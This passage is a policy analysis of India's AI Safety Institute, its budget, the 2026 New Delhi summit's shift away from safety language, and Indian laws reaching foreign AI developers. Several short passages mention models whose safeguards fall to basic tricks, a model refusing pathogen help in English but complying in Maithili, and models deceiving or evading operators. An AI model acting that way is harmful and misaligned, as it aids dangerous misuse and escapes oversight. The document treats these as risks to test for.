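The IndiaAI Mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar has an allocation of ₹20.46 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is a little over $2 million. It is about 0.2% of the mission's total budget, which is ₹10,371.92 crore according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The mission set aside five times the pillar's allocation for overheads and contingencies.

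The figure is the pillar's allocation, and the government may have given the Institute other money. If it has not, the Institute cannot afford many specialists. A salary of ₹1 crore a year might compete with an offer from a frontier developer's Bengaluru office, but if the Institute paid that to 20 people who could test frontier models, it would use up the pillar's five-year allocation in about a year and leave nothing for the 13 projects. Computing power is less of an obstacle, since the mission pays for chips from a separate allocation of ₹4,563 crore and testing a model takes much less computation than training one.

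Demand for the money also far exceeded supply. The Standing Committee records more than 2,000 responses to the first call for projects. The second round drew about 400 more, bringing the total to roughly 185 responses for each project the government selected. Many were no doubt weak, but India does not seem to be short of people who want to work on AI safety.

IndiaAI's description of the Institute does not name a director, give staff numbers or list any model evaluations. It also does not mention an agreement with a frontier developer for access to models before or after release. Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of the government's progress in July 2026, lists 686 fellowships and 27 data laboratories, and then notes that the government has set up an AI Safety Institute. If the Institute had evaluated a frontier model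 by then, the summary would probably have mentioned it. This is only weak evidence that no evaluation had taken place, since governments sometimes test models in confidence.

The Institute's international position is similarly unclear. India was not a founding member of the network of safety institutes, and IndiaAI's four functions do not include joining it. Participants at Ikigai Law's meeting considered membership essential because members share standards and knowledge. Joint exercises with more experienced testers would also be about the cheapest training available to an institute with few specialists.

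Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) appeared on 1 October 2026, some 20 months after Vaishnaw's announcement. The government says India already has such an institute, but the newspaper takes the purpose of these institutes to be testing AI models for risk and developing the science of measuring them. India has a mandate for an institute, a call for partners and a set of related projects, but it has not shown that it has an institute that does this testing and research.

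### Why Britain got further without a law

The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious comparison for India's institute, because neither has regulatory powers. The UK institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce. *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) describes it as a start-up within government, with a flexible approach to hiring and operations. Because India's institute is younger, it is fairest to compare it with the UK institute's early years.

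The British government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million, more than 50 times India's five-year allocation for its whole safety pillar, which is worth less than £2 million. The taskforce also had to promote AI adoption, and Indian salaries are lower, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

By May 2024, about a year after the taskforce began, the British institute had more than 30 technical staff in London. Some came from frontier developers and already knew how these companies train and test models. No comparable figure is public for the Institute's hub. Its partners may employ many good researchers, but a professor working one day a week on a bias project can't do the work of a full-time evaluator.

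India and Britain were both represented at Bletchley Park, where companies voluntarily committed to independent testing, but only Britain had a team ready to do it. In late 2024 the British team and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, with Anthropic's agreement. In India, work with a restricted frontier model has gone through the cybersecurity agency CERT-In rather than India's AI Safety Institute.

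The British institute also published test results for five models in May 2024. Several showed expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and basic tricks could get past the safeguards of all five. Regulators in any country could learn something from these results, but they were much less useful to a hospital choosing between products because the institute withheld the models' names. The public descriptions of India's institute contain no such results.

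Money and staff, rather than the lack of an AI law, partly explain why Britain tests frontier models and India apparently does not. Developers have reasons to cooperate with a good tester, who may find a flaw they missed and whose approval their customers value. They have much less reason to share an unreleased model with a body that has no evaluators or no secure place to keep it. Britain also had advantages that India cannot easily copy, such as Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and a prime minister who had made frontier safety the subject of an international summit.

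When access is voluntary, a company can refuse it or provide a model too late for proper testing, and the British institute cannot compel it to do better. A legal right of access would solve this problem for Britain, but it would not achieve much in India until the AI Safety Institute had staff who could test the models.

### What should an Indian institute test?

Many Indian specialists would say that frontier testing is the wrong goal. Sahiba of The Dialogue, a think tank that MeitY consulted, wants a safety framework for applications in industries such as healthcare, finance and logistics. She thinks trust in AI depends on culture and society as well as technology, so the Institute should identify harms within India's social and linguistic setting. The Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) gave the consultation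 the related perspective of a non-profit concerned with marginalised communities.

The best argument for focusing on risks particular to India is that nobody else will test for them. British and American evaluators already test whether models help with biological weapons. They are unlikely to check whether a model correctly interprets a farmer's mix of Bhojpuri and Hindi, or treats job applicants differently because their surnames suggest a particular caste. An Indian team would add little by repeating London's tests, but it might find something no developer had looked for by measuring caste bias.

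The Institute can also run these tests. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. Testers could write a set of applications and submit each one twice, changing only the surname. If the model approves 50% of one group and 55% of the other, about 1,600 applications in each group would usually be enough to detect the gap, even if the analysis ignored the pairing. A few graduate students could run the test through an ordinary subscription, without the developer's consent or knowledge.

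With ₹20.46 crore available, it is quite reasonable to start with surname-based tests, because testing for dangerous capabilities is much harder. Evaluators need specialists in biology or computer security, safe ways of handling the findings, and often a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

Others set the same priority because of India's position in the industry. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, calls India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He would keep model rules voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a deployed system causes systemic harm, but would make deployment rules binding in areas such as hiring and credit. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026)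 also see wider adoption and its consequences as India's more immediate concern. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) ask for India-specific rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI risks generally.

The case for frontier testing also starts from India's dependence on foreign models. Hindustan Times warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and "India will inherit their answers". British testers decide which dangers to look for, how much risk is acceptable and which results to publish with Britain in mind. They might judge that a model gives attackers only slight help against well-defended British networks. A rural hospital in Bihar with old software and no security staff could be much easier to attack with the same help. Without its own evaluators, India could accept or ignore the British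 verdict but could not check whether it held for India.

The newspaper's warning concerns what safety means "for the developing world", which could include language and caste as well as frontier risk. By August 2026, however, other commentators were asking specifically for work on frontier AI. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) treats frontier AI as a systemic operational and geopolitical risk, for which India needs stronger evaluation and oversight. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, call for independent system checks and tiered access rules.

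The two sides are closer on testing than on regulation. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that he wants an independent regulator for frontier AI "with actual teeth", able to delay an unsafe release. He also wants tests that take account of Indian languages, regional accents, caste and religion. Mangalwedhe opposes binding rules for models at this stage but thinks the immediate priority is being able to test AI systems independently. Padmanabhuni's company would presumably gain from more testing, but Mangalwedhe's agreement is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

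Some tests would also serve both purposes. A model might refuse in English to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen but explain it in Maithili, because its developer had checked the refusals in far fewer Maithili conversations. Testing for this takes people who know the language and people who can recognise dangerous biology, and Indian universities have both. The results would matter to every country where the model is sold, and they could give a frontier developer a practical reason to work with the Institute.

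The Institute could start by testing models with published weights, which requires no developer's permission. Anyone with enough chips can download such a model, remove its safeguards and study what it can do. When Vaishnaw announced the Institute, he also said that India could host one of these models, China's DeepSeek, on its own servers after security checks. He did not assign those checks to the Institute, but they would have suited it well. Testing these models would not reveal what the most capable closed models can do, and it would happen after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled. But it would train evaluators, and until India has them, developers have little reason to share anything more sensitive.

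The institute has better reason to start with language and caste than with frontier testing, especially on its present budget. The case for leaving out frontier testing altogether is weaker, because it assumes that other governments will look for the dangers that matter to India and share what they find. India has no public agreement with the British institute that entitles it to such testing or to the results.

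## The 2026 AI Impact Summit and the move away from safety

A country without its own evaluators can still try to influence frontier developers through international agreements. India joined two such agreements, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, before hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At Bletchley, governments warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "frontier".

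### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including India, China and the United States. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or through "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, to be met through measures such as testing and evaluation.

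They also affirmed human rights, fairness and privacy, and welcomed policies that would help developing countries build their AI capacity. The United States and China both accepted this short 2023 text, which covered safety as well as development.

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, May 2024) names India's minister as one of 27. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, such as helping to build biological and chemical weapons. India had agreed to work on capability thresholds a year and a half before its own guidelines left them out.

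Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made more specific promises at the same summit. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, they undertake to:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
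3. explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds
4. in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot.

If a company sets its threshold at helping someone make a pathogen and a new model crosses that threshold, the company has to bring the risk back below it or not release the model.

These commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, so a company under commercial pressure could set them high. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why. Although these were the strongest promises of the summit series, they gave India little direct say over frontier models. The companies promised to take advice on thresholds from their "home governments", where appropriate, and to share confidential details with them. A home government is that of the country where a company is headquartered, and none of the 16 is headquartered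 in India. A company could still choose to treat India as one of the other "trusted actors" in the text, but it does not have to.

### The New Delhi declaration

The Indian government organised its summit around three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or pillars, each with a working group. The pillars were skills, access to AI for social empowerment, trustworthy AI (the only one that covered safety), energy efficiency and resilience, science, sharing resources such as chips and data, and economic growth and social good.

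*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, calls the working group "Safe and Trusted AI". The matching section of the declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is headed "Secure and Trusted AI" instead. The working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of material for testing and evaluating AI systems, which appears to have become the Trusted AI Commons in the declaration.

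The section is three sentences long, about 100 words. In the second sentence, the endorsers note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments had written that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". The wording is so similar that the drafters in New Delhi may well have worked from the Bletchley text. If so, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects", removed the reference to actions, and changed "especially urgent" to "important".

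| Subject | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Seoul company commitments, 2024 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" | None |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Not named | None |
| Misuse | Named, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns | "Foreseeable use and misuse" | None |
| Testing | Safety testing by developers | Risk assessment before deployment | Shared tools and benchmarks |
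| Point at which a developer stops | None | When it cannot keep risks below its thresholds | None |
| Human rights | Protection affirmed | Not named | None |
| Security | A field in which AI is dangerous | Protection of unreleased model weights | "Security in AI systems" |

The New Delhi text keeps the word "trustworthy" from Bletchley but mostly uses "security" where "safety" was used before. Security can mean protecting AI systems from attackers, or protecting a country from what people do with AI. The UK AI Security Institute tests for the second kind of danger, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The New Delhi text doesn't define the term, but its phrase "security in AI systems" suggests the first meaning. Even if a developer guarded a model's weights perfectly, the model could still deceive its operators or help a customer make a pathogen.

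Singh and colleagues credit India with broadening the earlier focus on safety to include security. That seems generous, because cybersecurity and biotechnology were already the main worries at Bletchley.

They also count references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations: 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Bletchley figure is right only if it includes every use of "safe" and "safety", since the exact phrase "AI safety" occurs four times. The New Delhi declaration, which is about two pages long, uses neither word but uses "voluntary" ten times.

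Some press accounts made the declaration sound firmer than it is. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the words "ethical" and "transparency" do not appear in the published text.

### The Frontier AI Impact Commitments

The companies signed a separate document. On 19 February 2026 Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contain two voluntary promises. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, sets them out:

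- **Evidence on use.** Companies will publish statistics, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data, on how people use their AI. Governments could then see how it affects jobs, skills and the economy.
- **Multilingual evaluation.** Companies will work together on testing AI systems in different languages and cultural settings, and will develop benchmarks for languages that existing tests neglect.

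Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, names 11 of them: seven foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). Of these 11, only the seven foreign companies had also signed in Seoul.

The second promise is worth having. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind. They report that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and that tests translated from English can miss what matters locally. A health test written for Western patients may barely cover tuberculosis, which is common in India. A hospital in Patna that wants to give patients a Hindi chatbot needs tests that reflect its patients' language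 and illnesses.

The promise could also help frontier safety if companies checked that their models refuse dangerous requests in every language. But its stated purpose is to make models work well for more people, and a company can keep the promise by measuring only how accurately its model answers ordinary questions.

The usage data will probably not help with catastrophic risk. Such statistics are good at showing common uses, like the use of Claude for software in India. If three of the roughly one million conversations in Anthropic's November 2025 sample had been attempts to plan an attack, they would have made up 0.0003% of the sample and been rounded to zero. Anthropic also took that sample three months before the summit, so at least one signatory was already doing what it promised there.

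Neither New Delhi commitment includes a risk threshold, a risk assessment before release, protection for model weights or any condition under which a developer would withhold a model. A company that released a model past its pathogen threshold without effective safeguards would break its Seoul commitment, but it could still meet both New Delhi commitments by publishing its usage statistics and testing the model in Hindi.

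The New Delhi commitments do not cancel the earlier ones. But Vaishnaw could have asked the foreign signatories to reaffirm their Seoul promises, a small request since they had already made them. He could also have invited the four Indian companies to adopt those promises. This would have had no immediate effect, because the promises apply only to frontier models, but it would have settled what the companies owed the public if they ever built such models.

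According to The Asia Group, the usage statistics are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. Companies are to report progress through existing channels such as the framework for the G7's Hiroshima process. During the summit, Anthropic announced that it would develop locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. In April 2026, Bhatia and colleagues warned that multilingual testing could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results and evaluators independent of the developers to run tests as well.

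### The case for a development summit

Support for the declaration grew after the summit ended. Nolan reported 88 endorsers on 23 February 2026, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives the total as 92 by 12 March. The ministry's list still had 92 on 31 May: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

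India's defenders say that a development agenda brought in countries that the safety summits had left out. The lists of endorsing countries largely support this. Of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text, 63 had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-one of those are members of the EU, which took part at Bletchley separately, so 42 is a fairer count of newcomers. They include Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Nepal, Senegal and Tanzania. Only two countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, Nigeria and Türkiye, did not endorse the New Delhi text.

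Singh and colleagues reasonably argue that rules for AI should serve developing countries and not only reflect the concerns of those who build frontier models. A clinic in Ethiopia that can't afford any AI system gains no noticeable benefit from a threshold in a Californian company's safety framework. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, welcomes the summit's tagline, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", for making it respectable to talk about human flourishing. She doubts that any credible Western summit would have used it. *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, similarly regards the emphasis on health, farming and education as a useful corrective to a debate fixed on existential risk.

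All of this explains why the declaration includes development, but not why it leaves out safety. The governments at Bletchley had addressed both, and a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would reach developing countries as well as rich ones.

The stronger defence is diplomatic, because the United States signed the statement in New Delhi a year after refusing to sign the one from the Paris summit in February 2025. In Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, still told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules.

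That may be so, but the signature is weak evidence for it, because the declaration commits its signatories to almost nothing. Britain's signature is odder, since it declined to sign the Paris statement partly because that text did not go far enough on national security, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention national security. China also endorsed the declaration, though Perrigo describes it as all but absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

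India probably could not have kept the safety language and still won the Trump administration's support. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about catastrophic harm in 2023, but the American government at the time was a different one with its own safety agenda. India therefore had to choose between a text that addressed frontier risk and one that both AI superpowers would sign. Choosing the second is defensible if the wide membership leads to something more substantial later.

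### Critics who wanted different things

Many people disliked the outcome, but restoring the old safety language would have satisfied only some of them.

One group thought the summit had neglected frontier risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was less critical, saying it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements on safety.

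Brakel's contrast between the corridors and the documents is fair, because advanced AI and its safety got attention at the summit but this did not affect what governments and companies signed. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, which covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to add specific safeguards if a model is found to have a specific ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere set up a network for AI safety research suited to developing countries.

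Erika Guevara Rosas of Amnesty International complains in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that speeches about inclusion glossed over what AI was already doing in India. Amnesty had investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad and an automated system in the state of Telangana that shut thousands of people out of support for food, income and housing. She wants binding rules that prohibit technologies incompatible with human rights. She counts the Indian state among the offenders, which critics of frontier developers usually don't do.

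A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute, an American research group that opposes the concentration of power in big technology companies, published a critique titled *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) observe that the original vision of a safety summit had been "diluted over time", but they do not want to return to it. They argue that the Bletchley and Seoul texts covered a narrow band of future risks, neglected labour, competition and children's safety, and created an illusion of progress by making voluntary promises look respectable. They expected India's agenda to suit the big American companies, which would gain users and data while Indian start-ups built on models they did not control.

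Some of this criticism came from the Global South, which the summit was supposed to represent. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, said the event promised "little more than spectacle" (JURIST, *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, 2026). Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American group, wrote that the main outcome favoured the agendas of the big technology companies.

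Both camps think voluntary promises are too weak, and the declaration disappointed both by dropping "rights" as well as "risk". But their remedies hardly overlap. A duty to test whether models can help people make pathogens would not help a family in Telangana that lost its food ration to a software error, nor would a ban on facial recognition stop an AI agent from evading its operators. To satisfy both camps, the Indian government would need separate measures, and those protecting rights would restrict its own police and welfare offices.

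### How much was India's doing

The move away from safety began before New Delhi. The Paris summit's statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026) describes the Paris summit as a shift away from concern about "speculative catastrophic risks". Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Some policymakers told Nolan that New Delhi was the natural next step after Paris.

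India had itself co-chaired the Paris summit with France. The Paris statement moved safety down the agenda, but in it 58 countries still called for AI that was "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The New Delhi declaration removed safety from the agenda and changed the wording to "secure, trustworthy and robust".

The Indian government's own guidelines, then only three months old, listed loss of control as a category of risk, and its working group had started out with "safe" in its name, so it would be wrong to conclude that the government had stopped believing in the risks. The endorsers promised to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", so India's undertakings from Bletchley and Seoul formally remain in place. Singh and colleagues, who are sympathetic to India's approach, say only that India did not push for safety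 to be included.

The most likely explanation, though the published texts can't prove it, is that India dropped the word "safety" because it wanted American support more than it wanted to keep the word. In the same week as the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a supply-chain alliance led by the United States, and the two governments pledged to favour growth over restriction when they regulate AI. With those negotiations under way, India had strong reason to avoid a dispute over a paragraph on catastrophic risk.

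## What Indian law can already demand of foreign developers

The New Delhi declaration places no definite obligations to India on frontier developers. On 1 March 2024, two years before the declaration, MeitY told online platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models in India, but it dropped the demand two weeks later. As of early December 2026, no Indian law requires a frontier developer to get approval before releasing a model. Several laws do apply to foreign developers, but they concern content, incidents, personal data or market power. CERT-In's powers come closest to regulating what a model can do, but they cover only cybersecurity.

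### The permission requirement of March 2024

A journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist", and the answer outraged the government shortly before a national election. The Internet Governance Project (2024), an American research group, reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and a breach of Indian law.

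The advisory that followed, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), required platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label the output of such models as fallible. Other paragraphs covered bias, threats to elections and permanent metadata for synthetic content. Platforms had 15 days to report on their compliance.

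The legal basis was thin. The ministry referred in general terms to the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and to the IT Rules of 2021, which the government made under section 87 of the Act. The rules set duties for intermediaries, which are companies that store or transmit information on behalf of others, such as social networks, search engines and internet providers. Section 79 of the Act protects an intermediary that performs these duties from liability for what its users post. This protection is known as safe harbour.

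This arrangement does not obviously allow a ministry to license AI models. Tripathy (2024), in the law firm commentary *Analysis*, points out that MeitY cited no specific provision and that the permission requirement was arguably an overreach, because the Act gave the ministry no power to create a licensing system. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that advisories are not binding under Indian law.

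The requirement was also unworkable. As Tripathy notes, India had no testing standard or recognised laboratory for establishing whether a model was reliable, and MeitY did not explain how to apply for permission or what information to submit.

Critics in the industry feared a return of the "licence raj", the system of permits that held back Indian business for decades. Chandrasekhar replied that the requirement applied to significant platforms and not to start-ups, but the advisory made no such distinction. The Internet Governance Project also found it inconsistent that the many errors in answers from Krutrim, a recently launched Indian chatbot, had attracted much less attention than Gemini's troubles.

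According to Business Today (2024), the advisory went to eight social media and messaging services. The list pairs Google and YouTube with Gemini, and Microsoft and LinkedIn with OpenAI. MeitY was working with rules for social networks, and it seems to have had no better way to reach OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, than through LinkedIn, which is owned by OpenAI's investor Microsoft.

The replacement advisory of 15 March 2024 removed the need for permission. According to a summary by the law firm Saraf and Partners, platforms could offer an under-tested model as long as they labelled it as possibly unreliable. The new advisory kept the paragraphs on bias, elections and metadata.

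In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) sees the reversal as evidence of the government's agility. The reversal was quick, but the ministry had announced a power it could not show it had, and a more careful ministry would have looked for the legal basis first.

The episode shows that the government was willing to restrict AI models, at least when it was worried about elections and criticism of the prime minister. It is much weaker evidence that the government wanted to control dangerous capabilities. The restriction covered only under-tested or unreliable models, so the developer of a thoroughly tested model that reliably writes working attack code could have released it without asking permission.

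MeitY still governs partly by advisory. On 2 December 2026 it issued one calling on platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). It has also tried to make advisories binding through a draft rule, dated 30 March 2026, that would make compliance a condition of safe harbour (MeitY, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders*, 2026). Platforms could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, as ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* explains.

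Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises the draft because platforms would have to follow a wide range of executive instructions to keep their legal protection. The rule was still a proposal on 22 August 2026. The ministry might bring it into force separately from the other amendments, according to an official quoted in Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

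The draft rule would probably not have given the 2024 permission requirement legal force. It requires each advisory to name its legal basis, be consistent with the Act and help carry out duties already in the rules. The rules contain no duty to get a model approved.

### How far the existing laws reach

A law's usefulness against frontier risk depends on whether it applies to foreign companies, whether it applies before a model's release, and whether it concerns what the model can do.

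| Power | Company abroad? | When it applies | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences and compensation under the IT Act | Yes, if a computer in India is involved | After harm | Damage and unauthorised access |
| Blocking, section 69A of the IT Act | Yes, by cutting off access from India | Once the service is online | Information and software, on listed grounds |
| Intermediary duties, section 79 and the IT Rules | Yes, if the service is an intermediary | Once the service is open to users | Content |
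| CERT-In directions, section 70B of the IT Act | Yes, if it serves Indian users, on CERT-In's reading | Mostly after an incident | Cyber incidents |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Yes, if it offers goods or services in India | During training too, once the duties begin | Personal data |
| Competition Act | Yes, if Indian markets are affected | Before some mergers, otherwise after the conduct | Market power |

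Section 75 of the IT Act extends the Act's offences to people of any nationality outside India if their conduct involves a computer or network in India. Collecting a fine or gathering evidence abroad is harder than claiming jurisdiction, but OpenAI and Anthropic have set up in India, so officials have someone to summon. Timing and subject matter are bigger obstacles than distance.

### Blocking and intermediary duties

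Section 69A lets the central government order intermediaries to block public access to information on grounds such as national security, defence and public order. The Act's definition of information includes software. In June 2020 the government used this section to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, so it could very probably block a chatbot the same way. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes this power from the section 79 route, which targets unlawful content.

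India could block a model on the day it goes on sale, before it has harmed anyone. But the block would only stop people in India from using the model, so a criminal abroad could still use it to attack an Indian hospital. If the developer has published the weights, people in India could also keep using copies they have already downloaded.

A more basic problem with the intermediary rules is that nobody has settled whether a chatbot's provider is an intermediary. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, was asked this in Parliament on 29 July 2026 and said it depended on the service's nature and functions. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* had called for an amendment to settle this. In their view, safe harbour would not cover many systems that generate content, because section 79 protects companies that pass on other people's material without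 changing it.

This uncertainty weakens the government's main threat, which is the loss of safe harbour. Meta badly needs that protection because it cannot check every post on Facebook before publication. The government put it in question in September 2026 by challenging Meta's status as an intermediary over its advertisements, as Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reports. But a company whose chatbot writes its own answers may have no safe harbour to lose. It might then be liable for those answers under other laws, but the duties of intermediaries would not apply to it.

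The February 2026 rules on synthetic content show what the government can do when it uses its powers properly. It made them under section 87 of the IT Act, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The rules cut the time platforms have to carry out an official takedown order from 36 hours to three, and the time they have to remove sexual images from 24 hours to two, as MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, shows.

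These rules also restrict what some AI tools can produce. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, prohibited synthetic content must not come from an intermediary's own computer systems. A company that offers an image generator is therefore legally required to stop it from making prohibited images, perhaps by training it to refuse or by adding a filter, even if no one has yet made or shared one.

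India has already intervened over one frontier developer's product. In January 2026 MeitY ordered the social network X to review the safeguards of its chatbot, Grok, because people were using it to make sexualised images of women, and gave X 72 hours to report back.

The synthetic content rules would do little about catastrophic risk, however. According to Raghuvanshi's summary, they cover audio, images and video that appear authentic, whereas attack code and instructions for growing a pathogen are text. The older rules help slightly, because they include computer viruses among the information that intermediaries must tell users not to share. If a chatbot's provider is an intermediary, an official could reasonably ask how it discourages users from making and spreading malware. But the provider could comply with a good filter, regardless of what the underlying model can do.

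MeitY probably could not use section 87 to make a rule on testing frontier models before release. Its power under that section is to set duties for intermediaries, and a company training a model in California is not transmitting anything on behalf of anyone in India. A general duty on developers would need a new Act of Parliament, or at least an amendment to an existing one.

### CERT-In's reporting rule and its wider power

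In April 2022 CERT-In directed companies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing about them. By comparison, the EU's data protection law allows 72 hours to report a personal data breach. CERT-In also requires companies to keep system logs for 180 days. Its published guidance applies the directions to foreign companies that serve users in India, even if they have no office there.

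CERT-In's list of reportable incidents includes unauthorised access, malicious code and attacks on AI systems. It has no separate entry for attacks by AI systems, but unauthorised access is reportable whether a person or an AI system carries it out. IT ministry sources took the same view in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

The duty to report incidents to CERT-In helps it learn about attacks on Indian networks but tells it little about AI models. If testers in London find that a model deceives them or can take over a simulated power station, the duty doesn't apply, because no Indian system has suffered an incident. Even in a real attack, the victim will often not know that an AI model was involved. The developer may be able to tell from the model's logs, but only if it checks them.

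The 2022 directions rest on a broader power in section 70B(6) of the IT Act, which lets CERT-In call for information from companies and "any other person" to carry out its functions. One of those functions is forecasting cybersecurity incidents. An official could argue that CERT-In needs a frontier model's results on hacking tests to make such forecasts, and ask the developer for them before release.

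This would be an ambitious use of a power that CERT-In has mainly exercised over incidents, and a developer would have a good objection. Section 75 requires the conduct to involve a computer in India, and it is hard to see how a San Francisco company's failure to answer a letter would do so if nobody in India can use the model yet. CERT-In's case would be much stronger once the model was on sale there. The power is also limited to cybersecurity, so CERT-In could not use it to ask whether a model helps people make pathogens.

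### Personal data and competition

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies most clearly during training. It covers personal data processed abroad if the processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. The Act would cover a developer that trains a model on Indian customers' conversations to sell them a better chatbot.

Much training data may fall outside the Act, though, because the Act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. The guidelines' committee listed the scope of this exemption among the questions India still had to resolve. The Act's main duties have also not taken effect yet. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, to prepare. Digital India lists workshops in Hyderabad and Kolkata in November 2026 to help organisations get ready, alongside its *Explanatory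 note to Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*.

The Act sets penalties of up to ₹250 crore (somewhat under $30 million) for failing to protect personal data. But it's a privacy law, and a developer could remove every Indian's name and address from its training data and still produce a model that can break into an Indian bank.

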